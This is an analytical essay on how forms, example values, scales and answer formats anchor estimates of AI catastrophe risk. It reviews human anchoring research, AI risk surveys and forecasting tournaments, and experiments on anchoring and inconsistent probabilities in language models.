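Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2019), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, identify another cause of anchoring, which is that people avoid adjustments that seem extreme. They used the last digit of participants' phone numbers to decide whether people considered a small or a large distance from the anchor, which changed how extreme a given adjustment seemed. This affected participants' estimates even though they could see that the distance was random. A template's usual range might also affect how extreme an adjustment seems. If the template's example is 15% with a range of 5–25%, an author who believes the probability is 2% has to go outside that range, which may feel like a bolder claim than it is.

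The explanations suggest different fixes. If authors treat the example as information, labelling it as invented should remove most of its effect. If they adjust too little from any number they consider, the label will have less effect, and only a blank cell will work. Warnings are not a safe substitute. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues found that warning people in advance did not change anchoring, though the metastudy found that attempts to correct the bias reduced it. Leaving the example out takes no extra work and is effective under every explanation.

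### Scales, sliders and "50%"

The answer options on a form can act as anchors even when people report on their own lives. In a 1985 experiment, Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. Some people chose from a scale that ran from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours. Others chose from a scale whose lowest option covered everything below two and a half hours and whose highest started at four and a half. More people reported watching over two and a half hours on the second scale. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, almost the same as the original 0.50.

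Schwarz and colleagues proposed that people take the middle of the scale as typical and place themselves in relation to it. If people do this when reporting how much television they watch, they could easily do it when estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. A risk form whose lowest option is "under 10%" suggests that a normal answer is higher, and an expert who thinks the probability is 0.1% may worry about looking eccentric. The form also loses information, because that expert and one who thinks the probability is 9% tick the same box.

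A slider's starting position seems likely to anchor estimates, because respondents have to look at it and adjust from it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found mixed anchoring effects when they replaced typed numbers with a visual scale in a study of distances between cities, but the anchor in that study was a separate number. A slider's own starting position could have a stronger or weaker effect. Also, if the handle starts at 50% and a respondent does not move it, the recorded answer is 50% whether they considered the question or skipped it. A slider that shows no handle until the respondent clicks avoids this problem.

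Even when someone types "50%" deliberately, it can mean either that the evidence is balanced or that the person has no idea. Tversky and Kahneman call even odds a natural starting point for judging likelihood, so people who know little may not adjust away from it. Suppose eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and two write 50% because they have no view. The average is 11.6%, nearly six times the estimate of every expert with a view. The median is still 2%, which is a good reason to report medians, but it would rise to 50% if more than half the group had no view. A "don't know" option would separate the two meanings. In a template with a usual range, "50%, range 30–70%" looks like a considered judgement even if its author had no view.

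### Why people's ranges are too narrow

In studies of ranges, people typically choose a low value that they think has a 1% chance of being too high, and a high value that they think has a 1% chance of being too low. The truth should then fall outside the range 2% of the time, but in most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it fell outside about 30% of the time. Experienced people also set their ranges too narrow, and rewarding good calibration did not eliminate the error.

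If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that misses 30% of the time extends about 1.04 standard deviations either side of the estimate, while one that misses 2% of the time extends 2.33. The ranges in the studies would have had to be about 2.2 times as wide to miss only 2% of the time. By that measure, an author who writes ten points either side should have written 22. The multiplier may not apply to ranges around a probability, because the studies used quantities with known answers, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and a probability has no true value that could fall outside the range. But people are generally most overconfident on hard questions, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is among the hardest to estimate.

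Tversky and Kahneman attribute part of the narrowness of people's ranges to anchoring on one's own best guess. To set the high and low ends, people start from that guess and adjust too little. A table with the central estimate in one column and the range in the next encourages this mistake. If a form supplies a standard width, the person filling it in doesn't even have to consider how far to adjust.

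### Fixing the range and asking for confidence

On a form, respondents can either give a range that has a stated chance of containing the true value, or be given the limits and estimate how likely the true value is to fall within or beyond them. Someone with consistent beliefs would give equivalent answers both ways. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with 24 quantities. One group named a value for each quantity that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high, or a 10% chance of being too low (odds of 9 to 1). A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds for each. Their median odds were only 3 to 1.

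| Task | Stated probability | How often the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a value for a 10% chance | 10% | 24% |
| Judge the chance for a given value | 34% on average | 26% |

The group that chose values was overconfident by 14 percentage points, while the group that judged given values was too cautious by 8 points. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 25%, so the typical answer in the second group was very close to the truth, and people who stayed near even odds probably raised the average. Fixing the values in advance worked better here, but it also introduces a new anchor, since a person with little knowledge may start from 50% and stay there.

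For AI risk, this suggests a form that gives an interval and asks for the probability that a checkable number will fall in it. For example, a form could ask how likely it is that the median in a survey of specialists next year will fall between 5% and 15%. Most scenario tables instead fix the width of the range and never ask for a confidence level, so a reader cannot tell whether the author thinks the range has a 50% or a 98% chance of containing a given number.

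Asking for low and high values before the best guess should also help if the guess is what keeps ranges narrow. The experiment with 24 quantities supports this only indirectly, because the second group answered a different kind of question rather than the same questions in a different order. The low value could also anchor the high one. Even so, an author who has to name both ends first must at least consider what would make the probability very low or very high, which a preset width lets them skip.

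### Equal widths make unequal claims

Ranges of the same width in percentage points can express very different amounts of uncertainty, as converting the probabilities to odds, p/(1 − p), shows. New evidence changes odds by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the scenario will happen than if it won't. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A fall from 25% to 5% therefore divides the odds by 19/3, or about 6.3. A fall from 45% to 25% is also 20 points, but it divides the odds by only about 2.5.

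The table shows the range 20 points either side of different central estimates. The last column instead shows the range from dividing and multiplying the odds by 2.4, which is roughly equivalent to ±20 points at 45%.

| Central estimate | ±20 points | Low end divides odds by | High end multiplies odds by | Range at an odds factor of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30–70% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 29–71% |
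| 45% | 25–65% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 25–66% |
| 35% | 15–55% | 3.1 | 2.3 | 18–56% |
| 25% | 5–45% | 6.3 | 2.5 | 12–44% |
| 20% | 0–40% | no limit | 2.7 | 9–38% |
| 5% | impossible | – | – | 2–11% |
| 1% | impossible | – | – | 0.4–2.4% |

At an estimate of 25%, the range looks symmetric in percentage points but extends much further below the estimate than above it in log odds. At 20%, the low end is zero, so the range includes the possibility that the scenario is impossible. For narrow ranges, a half-width of h around an estimate p corresponds to about h/(p(1 − p)) in log odds. This is smallest at 50%, about five times as large at 5% and about 25 times as large at 1%.

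A range is supposed to describe how uncertain the author is, so the strength of evidence needed to reach each end matters more than the distance in percentage points. Percentage points are the right unit for some other purposes, such as calculating expected loss. If a catastrophe would cause a fixed loss, a rise from 5% to 25% adds as much expected loss as a rise from 45% to 65%.

A fixed width also limits the central estimates that an author can give. If the range extends 20 points either side, the estimate must lie between 20% and 80% for the range to stay within 0–100%. An author who believes the probability is 5% can depart from the form's rules and write an uneven range, cut the range off at 0–25%, or raise the estimate to 20%, which quadruples the stated risk.

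These limits compound when the probabilities of several premises are multiplied. Five of the six premises on the Longterm Wiki's catastrophe page have ranges of 20 points either side. If all six had to, no central estimate could exceed 80%, and their product could not exceed 0.8⁶, or 26%. An author who was 95% sure of every premise could not report the resulting 74%. The format would also rule out the 0.1% that Thorstad gave to one of Carlsmith's premises. A standard odds factor would allow all these estimates, but it would still give a premise with decades of data the same uncertainty as one that nobody has studied.

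## Surveys and tournaments on AI risk

A form may have less effect on people who study AI risk than it had on the participants in these experiments. The largest body of evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute collected estimates from several groups and tried two ways of asking with one of them.

### The tournament and its medians

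The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other large risks. They first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts.

The institute gave prizes for good written explanations. It could check forecasts for the next few years against events, but not forecasts for 2050 or 2100. For years after 2030, it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted how other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the most accurate predictions scored highest.

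Hadshar and the institute reported these final medians in their write-up of the tournament's AI results. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
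| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups answered the same questions and had the same background material, which included earlier experts' estimates where these existed. Yet the experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and for 2030 it was 200 times as high. The form of the questions cannot explain those gaps because both groups shared it. It also did not keep individual estimates close together, since the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. It could still have raised or lowered everyone's estimates together, which a comparison between groups would not reveal.

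The superforecasters also seem to have avoided one effect of splitting a list. In support theory, the probabilities people give to the separate causes of an event usually add up to more than the probability they give to the event itself. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, biological threats and non-human causes add up to 0.47%, less than their 1% median for extinction from any cause. This is mild evidence, because medians don't have to add up and the 1% also covers causes that had no question of their own.

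The estimate depended heavily on whose forecasts were counted. Among the fifth of AI experts who did best at reciprocal scoring, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole. That group had only five people, and skill at predicting other people's opinions may not carry over to predicting extinction. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may just reflect how often they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall on 38 near-term questions, so events have not settled whose forecasts are more reliable.

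### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Its tournament report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), compares the percentages they gave with answers from a follow-up survey of the same sample. In the follow-up, respondents were asked to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten example probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

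| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The tournament's experts and superforecasters, who answered in percentages, gave median estimates of 6% and 1% for extinction from any cause. Changing the answer format moved the public's estimate by far more than the gap between any two of these groups.

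The median may have fallen for reasons other than anchoring, because at least three things changed at once. People wrote odds instead of percentages, they saw examples of rare events, and they were answering for the second time. Any of these could have lowered the median, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

The percentage format probably pushes answers up, because 1% is the smallest whole percentage above zero and many people use it to mean "very unlikely". In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that asked Americans about the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was around 15% (Rethink Priorities, 2024). Some people do write decimals, as the superforecasters' 0.0001% shows, but few members of the public are used to thinking in thousandths of a percent.

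The "1 in X" odds format has its own faults. Respondents can easily make the risk a thousand times smaller by adding three zeros to X. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also warns that readers comparing "1 in X" figures may take the larger X for the larger probability. If some respondents made the same mistake, they would have entered a very large X to express a high risk.

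The examples may have worked as anchors or as useful information. Someone who has just read that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president has a feel for what such a number means. The median estimate for extinction was below 1 in 10 million.

That answer is hard to defend, because the superforecasters put extinction from non-human causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, which is roughly 650 times the public's new figure for all causes together. The low answer is therefore no more likely to be the public's real belief than the high one. Most respondents probably had no settled belief, and a form can shift such people's answers to almost any value.

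A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of four versions of the question, using either percentages or odds, with or without the examples of rare events. The percentage version with examples would list lightning as 0.0003%. If the examples were the main cause of the low answers, people who saw them would give low answers in both formats.

The format's effect on specialists matters more than its effect on the public, because policymakers quote specialists' medians. A member of the institute's staff thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters handle probabilities easily. This is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If odds and examples shifted the AI experts' estimates a third as far as the public's on a logarithmic scale, their 3% estimate for AI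 extinction would fall to about 0.04%.

Estimates can also differ widely when surveys all ask for percentages. Rethink Priorities' median of about 15% for human extinction from AI by 2100 is more than seven times the 2% in the tournament's public survey. The surveys agree better on extinction from any cause. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an online study of 395 Americans, found medians of 1%, 5% and 20% over 50, 100 and 500 years. The 100-year median matches the 5% that the tournament's graduates gave for 2100, but both samples answered in percentages, so the match may reflect the attraction of 5% as an answer more than the risk of extinction.

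### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run several large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers and gave different people different versions of a question about extinction. Each version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and respondents could type any number.

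| Cause and deadline in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |

The third version covers only extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, while the first covers any extinction caused by AI advances, including through deliberate misuse. The third probability should therefore be no higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

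The doubling of the median overstates the change. Respondents tend to answer 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of answers shift. The means differ by about three percentage points, or a fifth. Adding a deadline lowered the mean slightly, as it should, and did not change the median.

Questions about dates show a clearer effect. In the 2016 wave, some researchers estimated when machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated the chance of this happening within a given number of years. The first group gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance, while the second gave a median chance of 30% within 40 years, though the two answers should have matched. A scenario table with fixed dates would therefore make the same researchers look less confident of early progress than a table with fixed probabilities.

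Definitions moved the dates even more. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the equivalent date for every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The word "occupation" may have made people think of trust, law and custom, which they were told in the question to leave aside. An author could therefore shift a forecast by 69 years by choosing between two similar-sounding rows.

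### Bins and lists

Fixed answer options make it even harder to separate respondents' opinions from the effects of the question format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) adapted the first of AI Impacts' extinction questions for the audience of a talk at Harvard. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was also one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave the talk. The audience chose among seven bins: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

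Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% bin, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons for the difference, including an audience that had chosen to come, an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, more than two years of AI progress, and the use of bins.

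The bins are more suspect than the others because the audience's answers before the talk were close to what random ticking would produce. Four of the seven bins are at 40% or above, so 57% of random answers would fall there, and the average of the seven midpoints is 50%. In the audience, 57% chose one of those four bins, and the average answer was 50.5%.

After the talk, 61% of people chose the same bin again, and most of those who moved chose a higher one, which suggests that they weren't ticking bins at random. The averages could come from an audience split evenly between the worried and the unworried, or from one that had no idea and spread its answers over the options, and a reader cannot tell which. If there had been four bins below 5% and one above 40%, the same people might well have given a much lower median.

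Other surveys ask people to choose likely causes of human extinction from a list of threats. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities describes, people could pick up to three, and about 17% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war. In another 2023 survey, which allowed only one choice, 4% picked AI. Part of that gap must come from the number of choices, since someone who ranks AI third could pick it in the first poll but not in the second.

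Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a preprint by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, who asked over 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, without giving them a list to choose from. Only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone can give extinction a 5% probability and still worry more about misinformation. The two questions measure different things, though news stories often treat them as rival measurements of the same opinion.

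### Five levels of harm for 24 risks

MIT's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is a better place to look for equal shares, because its experts used the same five-level form for 24 different risks. Assuming organisations take no further measures by 2030, the experts gave six of the risks an average probability of catastrophic harm below 10%, less than half the equal share of 20%.

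The answers clearly vary with the subject. Experts ranked dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks, ahead of risks such as toxic content. Their answers also changed with the conditions in the question. When they assumed practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. Some drop was inevitable, because anyone asked to rate risks with and without safety measures will give lower numbers with them, but people who simply divided their points evenly would have shown no drop.

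The low end of the results looks less natural. Even with those measures, the average estimate for catastrophic harm was above 5% for all 24 risks, including AI systems working less well for some groups of people and the possible mistreatment of AI systems. In the earlier mixture formula for the pull of equal shares, a pull of 0.25 over five levels puts 5% on catastrophe even if the evidence supports zero. The decision analysts showed roughly that pull, so the form alone could produce a floor of about 5%.

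There are other explanations. MIT's definition of catastrophe includes civilisation-scale intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, and some experts may think many of the 24 risks could contribute to such a harm. A worried minority could also have raised the averages. If one expert in ten gave catastrophe 50 points and the rest gave it half a point, the average would be 5.45%.

The headline is also easy to misread because the two studies define catastrophe differently. In the MIT study, it means more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, while in the tournament it meant the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. An author who copied "at least 10%" from one study into a row based on the other's definition would report a probability that no expert had estimated.

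### Lists of experts' estimates

Authors who lack their own data often look up estimates from well-known people. The philosopher Toby Ord published one of the most quoted tables in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century and a 1 in 6 chance from all causes. Ord asked readers to treat the numbers as rough orders of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises the worry that people could anchor too strongly on them.

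*Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk* lists three sources for the figure its author gives people: about a 10%, or 5–19%, chance of human extinction by 2100. The first is an informal 2008 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with a total of 19%. The second is a 2018 article that cites the same survey. The third is the Stern Review on climate change, which assumed an annual extinction risk of at most 0.1% for its economic model, or 9.5% over a century. The three sources therefore contain one informal survey, counted twice, and a modelling assumption. A later author who found "about 10%" in several places could easily mistake the repetition for agreement.

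There is little direct evidence that such lists change people's estimates. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of people working on long-term AI risk, its author suggested as one possible reason for unusually high answers that respondents might have anchored on an online conversation they had been following. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a former believer partly attributes that belief to "anchoring on unjustified probability estimates". The same writer then proposes that AI safety work has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective, so rejecting one anchor evidently did not lead to a reasonable estimate.

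The lists also leave out people who don't give a number. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid but has declined to give a figure, and the critic Gary Marcus has only called it "pretty unlikely". People who think the risk is tiny have little reason to calculate it. A list compiled by the blogger Scott Alexander runs from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky. A reader could conclude from it that 2% is the lowest credible estimate, although half the superforecasters were below 0.4%.

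An author who finds a wider range of estimates still has to check what each one refers to. Hadshar's comparison table lists Ord's 10% alongside 0.0005% from another forecaster, James Fodor. But Ord's figure covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction, and other figures in the table have deadlines up to 50 years apart. The midpoint of these figures would combine answers to different questions.

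### Four months of other people's numbers

The tournament's results suggest that seeing a number is not enough to move an expert. Participants spent months reading one another's forecasts and had good reason to persuade each other, and the institute expected them to converge. But on the questions that had divided them most at the start, including extinction from AI by 2100, they disagreed nearly as much at the end (Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that neither side materially moved the other.

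This is good evidence against the idea that any visible number shifts an expert's estimate towards it. It tells us less about templates, because participants saw high and low estimates together, so any pulls could have cancelled out, whereas an example in a form usually comes alone. Participants also had to write their own forecasts before the discussions began, and if they anchored on those, anchoring would have kept the groups apart. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be, as one would expect if they started from their own number and adjusted too little. A search for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, the explanation favoured in the paper, could have had the same effect.

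Many experts had also seen the usual estimates long before the tournament. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A tournament that starts after people have formed their views cannot show how they formed them. The graduates in the public survey, who mostly had no such history, changed their answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands when the form changed. The most likely explanation is that templates matter most for authors who have not yet made up their minds, which includes most people asked to fill in a table on a new subject.

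The institute later tried a smaller, more intensive exchange with 22 people selected for their disagreement. Its research director describes the project in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours of work each, their estimates had hardly changed. Yet the two groups gave similar chances, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100.

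The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the world's population. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. The broader definition explains some of this, but both groups evidently expected serious danger at some point and disagreed mostly about when. A scenario table that stops at 2100 would show the concerned group's estimate as 250 times the sceptics'.

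## Experiments on language models as estimators

A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can change one number in the prompt and keep everything else the same. This makes anchoring much easier to measure in models than in people. The results also matter for templated assessments, because language models now write some of them, including the Longterm Wiki's.

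In a typical test, the model gets the same question once with a low number in the prompt and once with a high number. A third version with no number provides a baseline. Some researchers present the number as the result of a slot machine or a random-number generator. Others first ask whether the true answer is higher or lower than the number, as Tversky and Kahneman did. The simplest measure is the difference between the answers. Researchers who can see the probabilities the model assigns to all the possible answers can also compare those, which can reveal a shift too small to change the written answer.

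### Small models and the figure for people

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, compared answer probabilities in six open models, from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Llama-2-7B. The questions asked what percentage of United Nations members are, for example, Asian or French-speaking countries, after a sentence containing 10 or 65. For each answer from 0% to 100%, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability p that the model would write it, then took the weighted average:

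average answer = 0 × p(0%) + 1 × p(1%) + 2 × p(2%) + … + 100 × p(100%)

The higher anchor usually raised this average. The median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, which used the same two anchors. The anchoring index is therefore about 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for people.

This comparison does not show that models are only a third as easy to anchor as people. The human figure comes from a single question about African countries, which Valencia-Clavijo left out of the totals because the models might have seen the famous experiment in their training data. The people also had to say whether the true figure was above or below the anchor, while the models were given that question but did not have to answer it. Some models shifted by far more than 7 points on individual questions, and Llama-2-7B occasionally moved the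 wrong way.

The two figures also measure different things, since the human one compares median answers and the model one compares averages over every answer the model might give. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of repeating the anchor, and the other 80% is spread thinly around an average of 50. The average answer is 42 with an anchor of 10 and 53 with an anchor of 65, a shift of 11 points. Someone who looked only at the single most likely answer would see a shift of 55 points, from 10 to 65.

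### Larger and newer models

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions, repeating most versions of each question 100 times. In 60 of the questions, the model first had to say whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor. They counted these questions as anchored if the difference between the low-anchor and high-anchor answers was statistically significant and the anchoring index was above 0.4. In the other 40, the prompt only mentioned an irrelevant number, and they counted a question as anchored if the answers changed by more than 20% on average.

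| Model | Anchored after a comparison | Anchored by an irrelevant number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 33% | 5% | 22% |

The totals ranged from 22% to 61%, with the highest in a tiny version of Qwen2.5. The last two models in the table, which write out their reasoning before answering, had the lowest totals. However, they are also large, and their totals are only two to five percentage points below that of GPT-4o, which does not reason this way.

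Huang and colleagues conclude that most models anchor at least as strongly as people, whose anchoring index they put at 0.4 to 0.6. Their averages support this for the smaller models, but GPT-4o averaged 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.28. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers ignored the sign of each question's index, so answers that moved away from the anchor also raised the average.

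All of these models are now well out of date. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt said they came from a random-number generator. Jhang measured the index in logarithms:

index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

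The high anchor was always 2.25 times the low one. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the index averaged 0.946, so answers were typically 2.15 times as large with the high anchor as with the low one. In OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss-120b, it averaged 0.039, a difference of about 3%. The average was also small in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

This suggests that the best current models mostly ignore random numbers when they answer factual questions, but it is weaker evidence about how they estimate scenario probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash already answered so many practice questions correctly that Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for them. A model that can recall the height of a mountain has no reason to adjust it towards a random number, but it has no known figure to recall for the chance that governments will slow AI development.

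Another of Jhang's experiments resembles a probability template more closely. For each of 32 everyday decisions, the models estimated the probability that one of two options was better for the person concerned. Telling them that one option was a default, set at random, had no confirmed effect. Telling them that an independent adviser had looked into the person's circumstances and recommended an option moved the estimates by more than five percentage points in every model. An example probability in a style guide is probably more like the advice, because someone chose it and put it in a document that the model is supposed to follow.

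### Confidence and the path through the model

A strong preference for some answer, right or wrong, protects a model from anchoring more than knowing the right answer does. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, describe an earlier study by two of them in which confidently wrong models could resist anchors, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

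The way a model converts scores into probabilities helps to explain this. Suppose an anchor multiplies the odds of one answer by five. If that answer had a probability of 1% because another answer was far more likely, it rises to about 5%, and the model will still almost always give the other answer. If it had a probability of 20% because no answer was clearly the most likely, it rises to 56% and becomes the most likely answer. The size of the shift does not depend on whether the model's original top answer was true. By this reasoning, forecasts about AI catastrophe should be among the easiest estimates to anchor, unless the model has learned a firm figure from its training data.

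Huang and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model responsible for anchoring, using *activation patching* on ten anchored questions in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on a normal and an altered prompt, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how much of the original answer returned. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, and the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle. They took this to mean that anchoring is a shallow effect that later reasoning can dilute.

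Owusu and colleagues found that this is not true of every model. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice ones with nine options, put a slot-machine result before each, and compared the answers with those to a prompt that had a row of Xs instead of the number. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a low anchor moved the average answer down by 14% of the distance between the lowest and highest options, and a high anchor moved it up by 20%. The shifts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 6% and 2%. To trace the effect, the researchers used the score

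m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor's option

and looked for the internal connections that lowered m most when the prompt contained an anchor. In the Llama models these were mainly in the earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the Qwen models they were in the middle and later ones.

About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a circuit (a set of connections) identified with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. The same model therefore seems to process both similarly. Circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and the version trained to follow instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the low-anchor effect when the researchers chose them using that model, but only 29% when they chose them using its instruction-trained version. Anyone who edited a model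 to remove anchoring would therefore have to check it again after further training. Risk assessors mostly use commercial models whose internals they cannot edit, so for now they can only change the prompt.

### The number of listed outcomes

Forecasting systems usually ask a model about each event separately, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that nothing then ensures that the answers are consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model put the chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the chance that it would not at 88%. It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% when the question was worded as whether the toll would "reach four figures". These are examples of failures, so they don't show how often such failures occur,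 and the model was on a low reasoning setting. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that older models' probability judgments were inconsistent in ways that resembled people's.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) comes closest to a partition experiment. It tested a model called Jev on items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. When asked about each label separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 114% on average, and to more than 100% for 159 of the 160 items. For a label and its negation, the total differed from 100% by only about 6 points. Support theory describes the same pattern in people.

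A pull towards 50% on each yes-or-no question could produce part of this. In the mixture formula from the experiments on people, with a pull of λ, the total for three exclusive outcomes is

3 × λ/2 + (1 − λ) = 1 + λ/2

A total of 114% would imply a λ of 0.28, close to the 0.25 for decision analysts. But with such a pull toward 50%, the probabilities of an event and its negation would still add up to 100%, and Jev's did not. *Beyond Calibration* attributes both errors to Jev agreeing too readily with any statement that names a single label. This inflates the total once for each of the three labels.

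Asking for related probabilities together may help a little. The chance that two things are both true cannot exceed the chance of either one. Jhang had models estimate the combination and its parts, both in separate conversations and in a single one. When asked separately, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the combination 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, relative to its less likely part, than when asked in one conversation. Jev, however, gave nearly the same answers whether it got ten questions together or one at a time.

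No study seems to have varied the length of the list in a forecasting task, and none seems to have tested language models on filled-in scenario tables. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a system trained to forecast events, with instructions that tell the model to let the evidence pull its probabilities away from "a reflexive uniform split". This warning is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how often models split probability evenly without it.

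The number of options affects anchoring. When Owusu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct two options, 2% of questions showed the expected shift for both low and high anchors, compared with 66% with nine options. With two options, its answers moved away from the anchor on average. The basic version of Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed, at 87% and 85%. A result from a form with a few options may therefore not hold for one with more options, or for another model.

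### Round numbers

The evidence that language models tend to give round numbers is much stronger. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer general-knowledge questions, maths problems and questions about common misconceptions, then state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Multiples of five make up 21% of that scale but 89% to 97% of the models' confidence scores. Each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its scores, and no model used more than 28 different numbers.

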